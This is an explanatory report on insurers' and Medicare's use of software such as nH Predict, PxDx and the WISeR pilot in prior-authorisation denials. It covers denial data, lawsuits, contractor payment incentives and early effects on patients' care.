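A better way to measure wrong denials is to have clinicians review the files again for a sample of denials, appealed or not. The inspector general did this in a 2022 report on denials from 2019, and concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. Applied to the whole year's denials, that rate comes to 84,812 requests, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

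This result covers all kinds of care and predates the wide use of language models, so it is not an estimate for nursing admissions today. However, the 2022 report identified care after a hospital stay as one of the areas most prone to wrongful denials. Insurers had refused transfers to facilities that provide this care on the grounds that cheaper care would do, even when it was not enough for the patient.

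The inspector general had only counts for the 2024 requests. Healthcare Dive reports that the investigators acknowledged they could not tell from their data whether a denial was inappropriate. They plan to examine a sample of case files next, which could replace the range of 17% to 99% with an estimate.

### Insurers' figures for 2025

The federal rule that requires insurers to build electronic connections also requires them to publish some results each year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first set, for 2025, from 14 large insurers.

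| | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The same company can have quite different denial rates in different markets. UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 11% in Medicaid and 21% in the marketplace. Appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage, the only one of these markets where an upheld denial goes automatically to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested this as one reason, since it may encourage plans to look harder at the first appeal.

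The 12% for Medicare Advantage is not directly comparable with the 2024 figure, when insurers denied less than 8% of all requests, because the two were calculated differently. For the 12%, KFF weighted insurers' denial rates by membership, since insurers did not have to publish how many requests they received. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 100,000 requests and denies 20%, while the other receives 900,000 and denies 5%. Weighted by membership, the average is 12.5%, although the two insurers together denied only 6.5% of requests. KFF had previously found that Medicare Advantage insurers that require more requests per member do tend to deny a smaller share.

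An insurer can reduce its denial rate by requiring authorisation for services it nearly always approves. Exempting reliable doctors can raise the rate, because the remaining requests come from doctors whom the insurer refuses more often. The published figures leave out the type of service, the reasons for denials and reversals, and any role that software played. The median response time was about a day in each market, which KFF attributes partly to AI and electronic systems, but response times don't show whether the decisions were correct.

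Some of these gaps may close. CMS plans to make Medicare Advantage insurers report results for each type of service from 2027, though KFF expects the data to take several years to appear. A bill in Congress would require these insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI. The usefulness of those figures would depend on whether the bill's definition of such decisions covers denials that a doctor signs after reading an AI summary.

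### UnitedHealthcare before and after naviHealth

An insurer's overall denial rate can stay almost flat even when its rate for one kind of care changes greatly. Between 2019 and 2022, the overall rate at UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its denial rate for nursing admissions rose ninefold. The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations uncovered this rise after obtaining figures and more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

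| Nursing requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealthcare began moving its nursing requests to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year of that arrangement. Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare was considering other tools. One pointed reviewers to relevant evidence in the record and cut six to ten minutes from each review. Another approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff.

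Early tests of the automatic approval tool led to faster reviews and more denials, according to minutes of an April 2021 meeting. The company explained that reviewers had found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. The Senate staff note that the document does not describe software issuing denials, but clinicians who used the tool refused more requests. A committee tentatively approved the tool in May.

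This is the most direct evidence that a tool which only approves requests can lead people to deny more of them, but it is limited. The minutes, as the Senate staff describe them, do not give the size of the increase, and no independent doctor checked whether the extra denials were correct. The tool sorted requests for medical procedures, so the test's results may not apply to nursing admissions.

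The rise in nursing denials is larger and better documented, but its cause is less clear. The pandemic changed hospital care and led Medicare to relax some admission rules from March 2020. These changes affected UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana alike, yet between 2019 and 2022 the nursing denial rate rose by 11.2 percentage points at UnitedHealthcare and 0.9 at CVS, and fell by 0.8 at Humana. The pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise at UnitedHealthcare, and something probably changed at the company itself.

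naviHealth is an obvious candidate, but UnitedHealthcare's denial rate had already tripled in 2020, the year before the move began. The move also changed several things at once. Requests went through a different company with its own staff, software and questions for providers. In April 2022 naviHealth told employees who took requests by telephone not to guide providers or give them answers to those questions. A policy like that could increase denials without any algorithm, because incomplete requests are easier to refuse.

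UnitedHealthcare also had a financial reason to prefer care at home. In 2022 traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a nursing stay and $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many home care requests in 2022 as in 2021. The company said the increase was unrelated to nursing denials and attributed it to new authorisation requirements, a change in Medicare's payment periods and patients' preference for home care since the pandemic.

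Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its nursing denial rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019, but this may not be a useful comparison. The Senate figures show only 65,897 nursing requests at Humana in all of 2022, while the inspector general counted 26,450 in June 2024 alone. A gap that large suggests that the two sources count requests differently. The Senate figures may, for instance, omit requests that contractors handled. If so, Humana's low rate is not evidence about naviHealth's effect on denials, and the apparent rise in that rate from 6.3% to 13.5% may not be real.

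CVS was already denying about 19% of nursing requests in 2019, two years before it introduced an AI product called Post-Acute Analytics to cut spending on nursing facilities. Its denial rate then stayed roughly level. This shows that an insurer can refuse many nursing requests without the product, though it doesn't rule out an effect in the places that used it.

Instructions to human reviewers may also increase denials. Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. In late 2021, the company trained more than 100 reviewers in sessions that stressed the high cost of these hospitals and offered ways to explain denials to providers. The Senate staff found no documents showing whether predictive software caused the rise. The training may not have caused much of it, because the rate had been 57.3% in 2019, before the pandemic.

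### The insurers' replies

All three insurers told the Senate staff that only people issue final denials on medical grounds. UnitedHealthcare added that nH Predict did not decide whether patients could enter a facility, and that a company presentation suggesting otherwise was mistaken. CVS accepted that reviewers could see its software's recommendations, but said it did not direct reviewers to read them or base decisions on them. These replies address who makes the final decision but leave open whether a recommendation influenced it.

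The industry also defends close review of such care. AHIP cites a 2018 report in which the inspector general estimated that Medicare had paid $5.7 billion for rehabilitation stays that were not reasonable and necessary. Some studies have found that Medicare Advantage patients use less care after leaving hospital than people in traditional Medicare, with equal or better results, although most of the data are from 2018 or earlier. This evidence makes it plausible that many denials are correct, but it doesn't show which ones. Insurers also object that the June 2024 data are out of date. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, says insurers have since dropped more than 15% of authorisations in the programme. If those were mostly requests that insurers used to approve, the change would reduce paperwork but barely change the number of denials.

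### Data that could separate software from policy

To isolate the effect of software, researchers would need records showing, for each request, the program's recommendation, whether the reviewer saw it before deciding, the final decision and the coverage policy in force at the time. They could then compare decisions for similar patients with and without the reviewer seeing a recommendation. Ideally, the insurer would choose at random which reviewers see it.

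A weaker alternative is to study a gradual introduction. CVS started using Post-Acute Analytics in Ohio and Kentucky and had approved it for 16 states by late 2022. With monthly denial rates for each state, researchers could check whether denials rose when the product was introduced, using states without it for comparison. Independent clinicians would still have to review a sample of the files, because the software might increase denials by catching requests that fail the criteria.

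In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to UnitedHealthcare for some of the missing information. They asked for yearly denials, appeals and reversals for each type of facility since 2023, and for the number of reviewers and how many were doctors. They also requested a list of the company's AI tools and its policies to stop those tools from unduly influencing clinicians. Finally, they asked about naviHealth's denial rate for nursing home residents, which was nearly 50% higher than other insurers'.

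According to the letter, UnitedHealthcare's nursing denial rate rose from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024, which would mean thousands more denials a year. At June's volume, a rise of 0.3 percentage points comes to about 1,500 more a year, and the two rates may not be comparable. Yearly totals could show whether denials rose as a tool arrived or as the number of reviewers fell, but not whether a reviewer followed a recommendation in a particular case.

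The inspector general has asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and its next update is due on 7 December 2026. Regulators could use the data to compare naviHealth's decisions with other reviewers' for the same kind of care, but they won't know what the algorithm recommended unless CMS also asks for the software's output.

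## What did the insurers' tools nH Predict and PxDx do, and what have courts decided?

nH Predict and PxDx feature in most arguments about automated denials, but they do different jobs. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, and naviHealth's staff use it while the patient is there. PxDx checks claims that doctors send to Cigna after treatment. Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over the tools. None of the three cases has reached trial, so the evidence consists mainly of internal documents that journalists obtained, the patients' allegations and the companies' replies.

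### What nH Predict does

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, nH Predict estimates the length of a patient's stay, the therapy the patient will need, the likely gains in physical function and the risk of a return to hospital. It also estimates how much help the patient will need afterwards and where similar patients went when they left. The patients allege that it makes these estimates by comparing a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025).

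Suppose Joan has a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan and goes into a nursing facility after her back operation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's Optum business bought, first approves the admission, then periodically reviews whether the plan should keep paying. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, handle these later reviews. Joan's coordinator uses nH Predict to plan her discharge and to help choose the date of the next review. On that date, the coordinator collects her records and either extends her coverage or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these doctors can refuse to pay, and UnitedHealth says that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that an Optum spokesperson called the tool a guide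 for families and providers that does not determine coverage.

UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it at all for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge accepted the second claim because the patients offered no evidence against it. If UnitedHealth is right, nH Predict can't explain naviHealth's high denial rates in June 2024, and naviHealth's criteria, staff or instructions are more likely causes. The lawsuits mostly concern decisions to stop paying for a stay that has already begun, rather than prior authorisation.

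According to the filing, naviHealth began some post-hospital work for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. It may therefore have contributed to the rise in the insurer's nursing denials in 2020, even though UnitedHealthcare had not yet begun moving its nursing requests to naviHealth.

### How an average can become a cut-off

Suppose the software could not distinguish Joan from ten earlier patients, who stayed 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 20, 26 and 35 days. Their average stay was 17 days, so a simple model would predict 17 days for Joan. That prediction is exactly right for the group as a whole, but it is off by an average of six days for the individual patients, one of whom needed more than twice as long.

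The prediction does little harm if the coordinator uses it to arrange a walking frame and home visits in good time. But if the insurer stopped paying on day 17 for everyone, three of the ten patients would lose a total of 30 days of care, and the average stay would fall to 14 days. If developers then retrained the model on the shortened stays, it would predict 14 days for the next patient like Joan, even though nobody was recovering faster. There is no public evidence on whether naviHealth has retrained nH Predict this way.

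A prediction can have a similar effect without a formal rule. If the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, Joan could lose coverage then unless her facility has evidence ready that she still needs skilled care. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the review dates using their own clinical judgement.

Pressure on staff could make the prediction harder to ignore. *Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025) summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that, according to internal documents, managers set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, so the target makes more sense as an average across many patients.

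A coordinator with 100 patients like Joan would have 1,700 predicted days and could exceed that total by 17 days. If the predictions were accurate, short and long stays would roughly balance, and the coordinator could meet the target without cutting anyone's care. But if patients needed two days more than predicted on average, the coordinator would have to cut 183 days.

The patients suing UnitedHealth also allege that the company disciplines and fires employees who deviate from the predictions. No court has ruled on that allegation or on the reported target.

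Carol Clemens, one of these patients, entered a nursing facility on 18 December 2023 with a doctor's order for a month of therapy. According to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth ended her coverage after ten days, when she could not walk without help or speak more than a few words. She lost her appeal and went home because she could not afford to stay. Three days later she fell, and three days after that she was taken to hospital with a severe brain bleed. The case has yet to establish whether a prediction influenced the decision to stop paying, or whether longer care would have prevented the fall.

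### The claim of a 90% error rate

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, the best-known figure about the tool. The claim dates from 2023, but it spread again in September 2026 in posts that presented it as breaking news, as Potter (2026) notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

The figure comes from appeals. In the similar case against Humana, the patients allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed, either by the insurer or by a federal administrative law judge. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

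As with the nursing denials of June 2024, the success rate of appeals doesn't show how many of the other denials were wrong. The problem is much greater here because the appeal rate cited is only 0.2%, compared with 18% for the nursing denials. If patients appealed 0.2% of 10,000 denials and won 90% of those appeals, only 18 denials would be reversed. The 0.2% may also be a share of all policyholders, including those who never had a denial, which would help explain why it is so low.

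A few patients can also account for many reversals. Sharon Merkley, one of those suing Humana, says it refused to pay for the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal. She says it refused five more times after a later hospital stay, again after successful appeals. If true, this is a serious complaint, but it adds a dozen successful appeals from one person to the count. The patients also allege that Humana pays most claims that reach a judge in order to end the case, and such a payment does not mean that anyone found the denial wrong.

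nH Predict predicts days of care rather than approving or denying it, so even a reliable count of wrongful denials would not give its error rate. A fair test would compare its predictions with the days patients needed, as judged by independent clinicians. To test whether the predictions act as cut-offs, researchers could check how often coverage ended on or near the predicted date, and whether those patients still met Medicare's criteria.

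### What PxDx does

PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". When a clinic sends Cigna a claim, the software checks whether the diagnosis code is one that Cigna accepts for the procedure. If a doctor orders a blood test for a tired patient, and tiredness is not an accepted diagnosis for that test, PxDx marks the claim for denial. In the *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), the patients suing Cigna allege that the company then let its doctors sign the denials in batches.

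The allegation follows a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, based on company documents and interviews with former Cigna officials. As Hilton (2025) recounts in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The patients repeat both figures in their complaint, but no court has checked them.

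At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor. A batch of 500 takes ten minutes, which is too little time to open the patients' files. However, the speed alone doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Some claims have a plainly unsuitable diagnosis code, and a doctor could correctly reject those in a second.

Cigna replies that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when a claim is denied. Some patients therefore still get a bill. Cigna also says the process speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, and that Medicare has long used similar checks. Alan Muney, a former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, described it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

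Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although it need not involve AI. The label matters less than whether a doctor made each decision, as Cigna's plans promised.

### What the courts have decided

The main rulings so far concern the insurers' requests to dismiss the cases. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so a ruling that lets a case continue does not establish that software denied anyone care.

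| | Lokken v. UnitedHealth | Barrows v. Humana | Kisting-Leung v. Cigna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | nH Predict | nH Predict | PxDx |
| Federal court | Minnesota | Western Kentucky | Eastern California |
| Start of case | November 2023 | December 2023 | July 2023 |
| Ruling on dismissal | February 2025 | August 2025 | March 2025 |
| Surviving claims | Breach of contract, breach of good faith | Breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment, fraud | Breach of fiduciary duty, unfair competition |
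| Deadline to request class status | 31 December 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 (proposed) |

Class status would let the named patients sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The insurers' responses are due between January and March 2027, so decisions on class status are unlikely before the spring. These deadlines come from Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that Cigna and its opponents submitted in August.

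Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on how private Medicare plans decide coverage. He let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise by reading the contract, without deciding what Medicare should cover.

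The Kentucky court applied the same reasoning in the Humana case. Humana argued that its coverage document was not a contract, but the document describes itself as part of one. McKnight's reports that the company also called the allegations false and argued that patients must first complete Medicare's four-step appeal process. The court excused them from this because it accepted, for now, their allegation that Humana answers successful appeals with new denials. One passage of the opinion treats the unjust enrichment claim as barred by Medicare law, but its final order lets the claim proceed. Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc*, which lists filings up to July 2026, shows mostly scheduling papers after this ruling.

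The patients suing Humana argue that they paid premiums for an individual assessment by medical professionals and did not get one. They could win on that basis without proving that any denial was wrong. A victory would show that Humana broke its promise about how it makes decisions, but not how often those decisions were wrong.

**Cigna.** The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) applied the summary judgment standard, under which a judge decides on the evidence, only to whether three of the six patients could challenge PxDx. Some press coverage wrongly called the ruling a partial summary judgment. A Cigna medical officer said that the company sends a separate letter for every PxDx denial, and that there were no such letters for these three patients. They offered no evidence to the contrary,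 so Judge Dale Drozd found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered the treatments. He let them revise the claims, but Cigna's answer about a month later still addressed the complaint he had ruled on.

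However, Drozd ruled against Cigna on the central issue. Cigna had promised in its plans that a medical director would determine medical necessity. It argued that PxDx met this requirement because its doctors use the software to approve or deny claims. Drozd held that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling settles what the promise means, at least for now, but the patients still have to prove that Cigna broke it.

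Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Its witnesses are giving evidence jointly for this case and Snyder v. Cigna, a class action in Connecticut that is also about PxDx. By August 2026, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch were the only named patients left in the California case.

In September 2025, the Minnesota court refused UnitedHealth's request to focus the first stage of disclosure on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in decisions about the named patients. On 9 March 2026, it ordered the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care. Those records could confirm or refute the reported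 1% target. The order also covers the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board and the savings the company expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth.

The company does not have to hand over the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. Without these, the patients will find it hard to measure the model's accuracy or test the 90% claim, though they may learn how managers expected staff to use nH Predict. The court postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage until later in the case. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

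## What happened when traditional Medicare adopted AI-assisted prior authorisation?

On 1 January 2026, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The pilot extends prior authorisation to 13 more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and will run until the end of 2031. A different technology company reviews the requests in each state.

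### How the pilot works

The services include epidural steroid injections for back pain, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. CMS chose 15 services but postponed two, deep brain stimulation and a procedure to treat narrowing of the spine. It left out emergency care and treatments where a delay would put patients at substantial risk.

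Suppose Joan has traditional Medicare and lives in Ohio, and her doctor recommends a steroid injection for the pain in her leg. The clinic can ask Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, to approve the injection in advance. The clinic can also treat her first and bill Medicare, which then holds the claim while Innovaccer checks her records. If Innovaccer decides the injection did not meet Medicare's rules, Medicare refuses to pay.

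Software can approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. Contractors should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. The pilot does not change Medicare's coverage rules.

CMS gave its reasons in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). It argued that paying for each service encourages waste, and cited an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022 on low-value care, which has little benefit or more risk than benefit. Members of Medicare Advantage plans receive 9.2% fewer of these services, and CMS thinks prior authorisation is a likely reason. Medicare's spending on five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million to $35 million per half-year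 between 2019 and 2023, after CMS began requiring authorisation for them.

CMS had less evidence for AI, which it described as "nascent". It cited one insurer's pilot that could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, which is a measure of speed. It also cited a study in which a model's recommendations on spinal surgery closely matched those of a group of doctors.

### What the contractors earn

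A contractor earns nothing for an approval, but each denial that lasts earns it a share of what Medicare would probably have spent. CMS gave no percentage when it invited companies to apply. Courthouse News quotes a figure of up to 20% from a lawsuit in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is seeking CMS records about the pilot. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), last updated in May 2026, sets the share at 25%. CMS revised the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

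For each lasting denial, the payment is:

average Medicare spending on the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average normally comes from the previous year's claims in the same state. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare refused on medical grounds in 2025. It stops contractors from profiting from savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's scores on measures such as accuracy and speed.

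For an invented service that costs Medicare $1,000, with a discount of 3%, the contractor would earn these sums:

| Outcome | Payment to contractor |
|---|---|
| Approval | $0 |
| Denial, then approval of a resubmitted request within 120 days | $0 |
| Denial, then a successful appeal | $0 |
| Lasting denial, high quality score | $242.50 |
| Lasting denial, lowest quality score | $218.25 |

The payment for a real service can be much larger. Medicare paid an average of about $17,200 each time a patient received a stimulator service in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026). A quarter of that is about $4,300.

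CMS replies in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that several safeguards discourage wrongful denials. It audits decisions, pays inaccurate contractors less and may remove the worst from the pilot. Clinics can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the contractor bears the cost of each new review. A contractor also loses its payment if an appeal succeeds.

The quality penalty does little to deter wrongful denials. A contractor that issued 1,000 correct denials of the $1,000 service would earn $242,500. If it added 200 wrongful denials that nobody overturned, and its quality score dropped to the lowest band, it would earn $261,900. Removal from the pilot is a more serious threat because the contractor would lose all its future payments.

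Appeals are also a limited restraint, because a clinic cannot appeal directly against a refusal to authorise treatment. It has to treat the patient, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it before it can appeal. Many clinics will not want to take that risk with an expensive implant, and the patient may have to pay if the appeal fails.

Resubmission is easier and probably protects more patients. A contractor can earn only one payment per 120 days for the same patient, service and provider, however many times it refuses, although a new request after that can earn it another. CMS originally planned to hold the money for up to a year when a clinic resubmitted a request. Under the current guide, it settles each quarter's payments at least 120 days after the quarter ends, and recovers the money if a later appeal succeeds. The contractor is therefore paid for a wrongful denial if the clinic gives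 up or if every resubmission in that period fails.

Contractors also have a reason to approve requests, because software can issue an approval cheaply while a denial takes up a clinician's time. For an inexpensive service, paying for that time may offset much of the reward for denying it.

The exemption scheme creates another conflict of interest. From July 2026, a clinic can skip the reviews if it has made at least 10 requests and the contractor has approved at least 90% of them. Contractors earn nothing from the requests of exempt clinics, yet their decisions determine which clinics qualify.

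### The first months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 and in September published about 1,000 pages of records, which Cohen (2026) describes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Contractors missed the 72-hour deadline on a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, denied more requests than it approved, according to EFF.

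For comparison, about 207,500 people in the six states received one of the pilot's services in all of 2024. Some patients probably account for several denials, since contractors can deny a request over missing paperwork and clinics can resubmit it. CMS also chose services it considered prone to misuse, so a higher denial rate than in Medicare Advantage would not be surprising. Still, the Virtix figure means either that most Washington requests broke Medicare's rules or lacked documents, or that Virtix was refusing patients who qualified.

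In Texas, where Cohere Health runs the reviews, about 62% of requests received initial approval, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the others, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had not passed at first, which suggests that they did not simply confirm the initial result. Nobody has reported how many of the remaining 16% of requests deserved approval.

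In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. It blamed changing requirements, unclear governance and too little time to test the system with clinics. CMS kept to its date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Innovaccer was still developing or testing some features in April.

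Ohio clinics nevertheless complained of long delays in March. One had waited more than six weeks for a tracking number, which Medicare issues for each request and the clinic must put on its claim.

### Which contractors CMS reprimanded

In October, EFF published letters that CMS had sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson's *Newsweek* article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes the letters and two companies' replies.

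| Contractor | Date of letter | CMS's complaint | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after a month's extension | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to clinics or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults that it said did not affect clinical reviews |
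| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denial | None in the release |

Zyter had joined the pilot about a month after the others. It said that it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February.

CMS demanded corrective action plans, which formally list the steps a contractor will take to fix its failures, from both Innovaccer and Virtix, though accounts differ on which contractor had to submit one. The letter of 20 February required a plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments if the company missed the plan's deadlines. On 2 September, Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported that CMS had required one from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit. Healthcare Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* called the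 order to Virtix the agency's first acknowledgement of the pilot's failures, but that article appeared before EFF published the letter to Innovaccer.

### Delays for patients

The most detailed figures on waiting times come from Washington state and appear in Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. In April the state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals, which said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks. At the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics, replies to requests took an average of 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural injections.

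Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, so the exact length of the delays is open to question. But CMS's own action against Virtix supports the claim that replies were late.

Hospitals also had difficulties with the Virtix portal. Only the employee who submitted a request could see its progress, so colleagues could not follow up when that person was away. Several hospitals hired staff or added hours to cope with the extra work.

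One Washington patient, 78-year-old Michael Edgerly, had such severe back pain that he could not drive or leave the house. Virtix denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could walk again after the treatment. The approval suggests he qualified all along, although his clinic may have sent new evidence after the denial.

Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a patient in Oklahoma who had received quarterly injections for several years. In February he drove two and a half hours to his clinic and learned on arrival that he needed approval first. He had to return about a month later, and spent ten hours on the road in total for one injection.

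### Failures of AI and failures of rollout

Most of the documented problems came from the rollout. A late portal or an unsent letter would delay a patient just as much if a nurse had made the decision without AI. CMS also left little time to prepare. By its own account, it announced the contractors on 6 November 2025, and clinics could submit requests from 5 January.

Failures of AI are harder to identify. The Washington hospitals say that denials often conflicted with the clinical criteria and gave no clear reason. If they are right, the software may have misread records, but a clinician could also have applied the criteria badly. The pilot's rules allow contractors to use "algorithmic decision logic" instead of machine learning, so a review need not involve AI in the usual sense. No AI was judging patients' cases where Innovaccer approved everything because its software was unfinished.

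EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy, bias and hallucinations. EFF's list of released records includes contracts, status reports and a guide to CMS's audits, but no such tests. CMS is still releasing documents, so tests may still appear. Neither CMS nor the contractors seem to have published a test of the software's accuracy.

If CMS published how often auditors disagreed with each contractor's approvals and denials, the public could see whether Virtix was unusually strict or unusually inaccurate. As with naviHealth, assessing the software itself would also require a record of its recommendations.

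### Effects on treatment

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Researchers drew on a database of electronic health records to compare use of the pilot's services in the six states with use elsewhere, before and after the launch. The results below come from the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*.

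| Fall in use, compared with trends elsewhere | January to March | April to June | Whole six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | 21% | 9% | 15% |
| Other services in the pilot | 21% | 18% | about 20% |

Use of the services that CMS had postponed did not change significantly, so the pilot, rather than a wider change in how doctors in those states treat pain, probably caused the fall.

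Delays can explain part of the fall. If every injection took place four weeks later than it otherwise would have, four weeks' worth would move from the first quarter to the second, and as many would move from the second to the third. That would lower the first quarter's total but not the second's. But use was still below expectations in the second quarter, so unless waits were still growing, some patients had probably gone without treatment or had a different one.

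The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was necessary. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes one of them, the physician Michael Barnett, who suspects that doctors are adapting quickly. He asks whether the extra work is worthwhile if it ultimately makes little difference to who receives care.

Separate results for each state might help explain the decline. While Innovaccer approved every request, any fall in Ohio would have come from paperwork, delays or doctors' reluctance to apply. In Washington, denials would also have contributed. A similar decline in both states would suggest that the requirement to ask permission matters more than the decisions.

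### How much Medicare could save

In February KFF predicted that the pilot would have only a modest effect in its first year. The services in the pilot accounted for 5.3% of traditional Medicare's spending on doctors and outpatient care in 2024, or $12.3 billion nationwide. Skin substitutes made up 83% of that sum, mainly because their average price had risen more than ninefold in five years, to $21,200 per treatment.

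Prior authorisation does not lower prices. In January 2026 CMS separately introduced a fixed national rate of about $127 per square centimetre for most skin substitutes, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to reduce Medicare's spending on them by nearly 90%, which would save about $9 billion a year based on 2024 spending.

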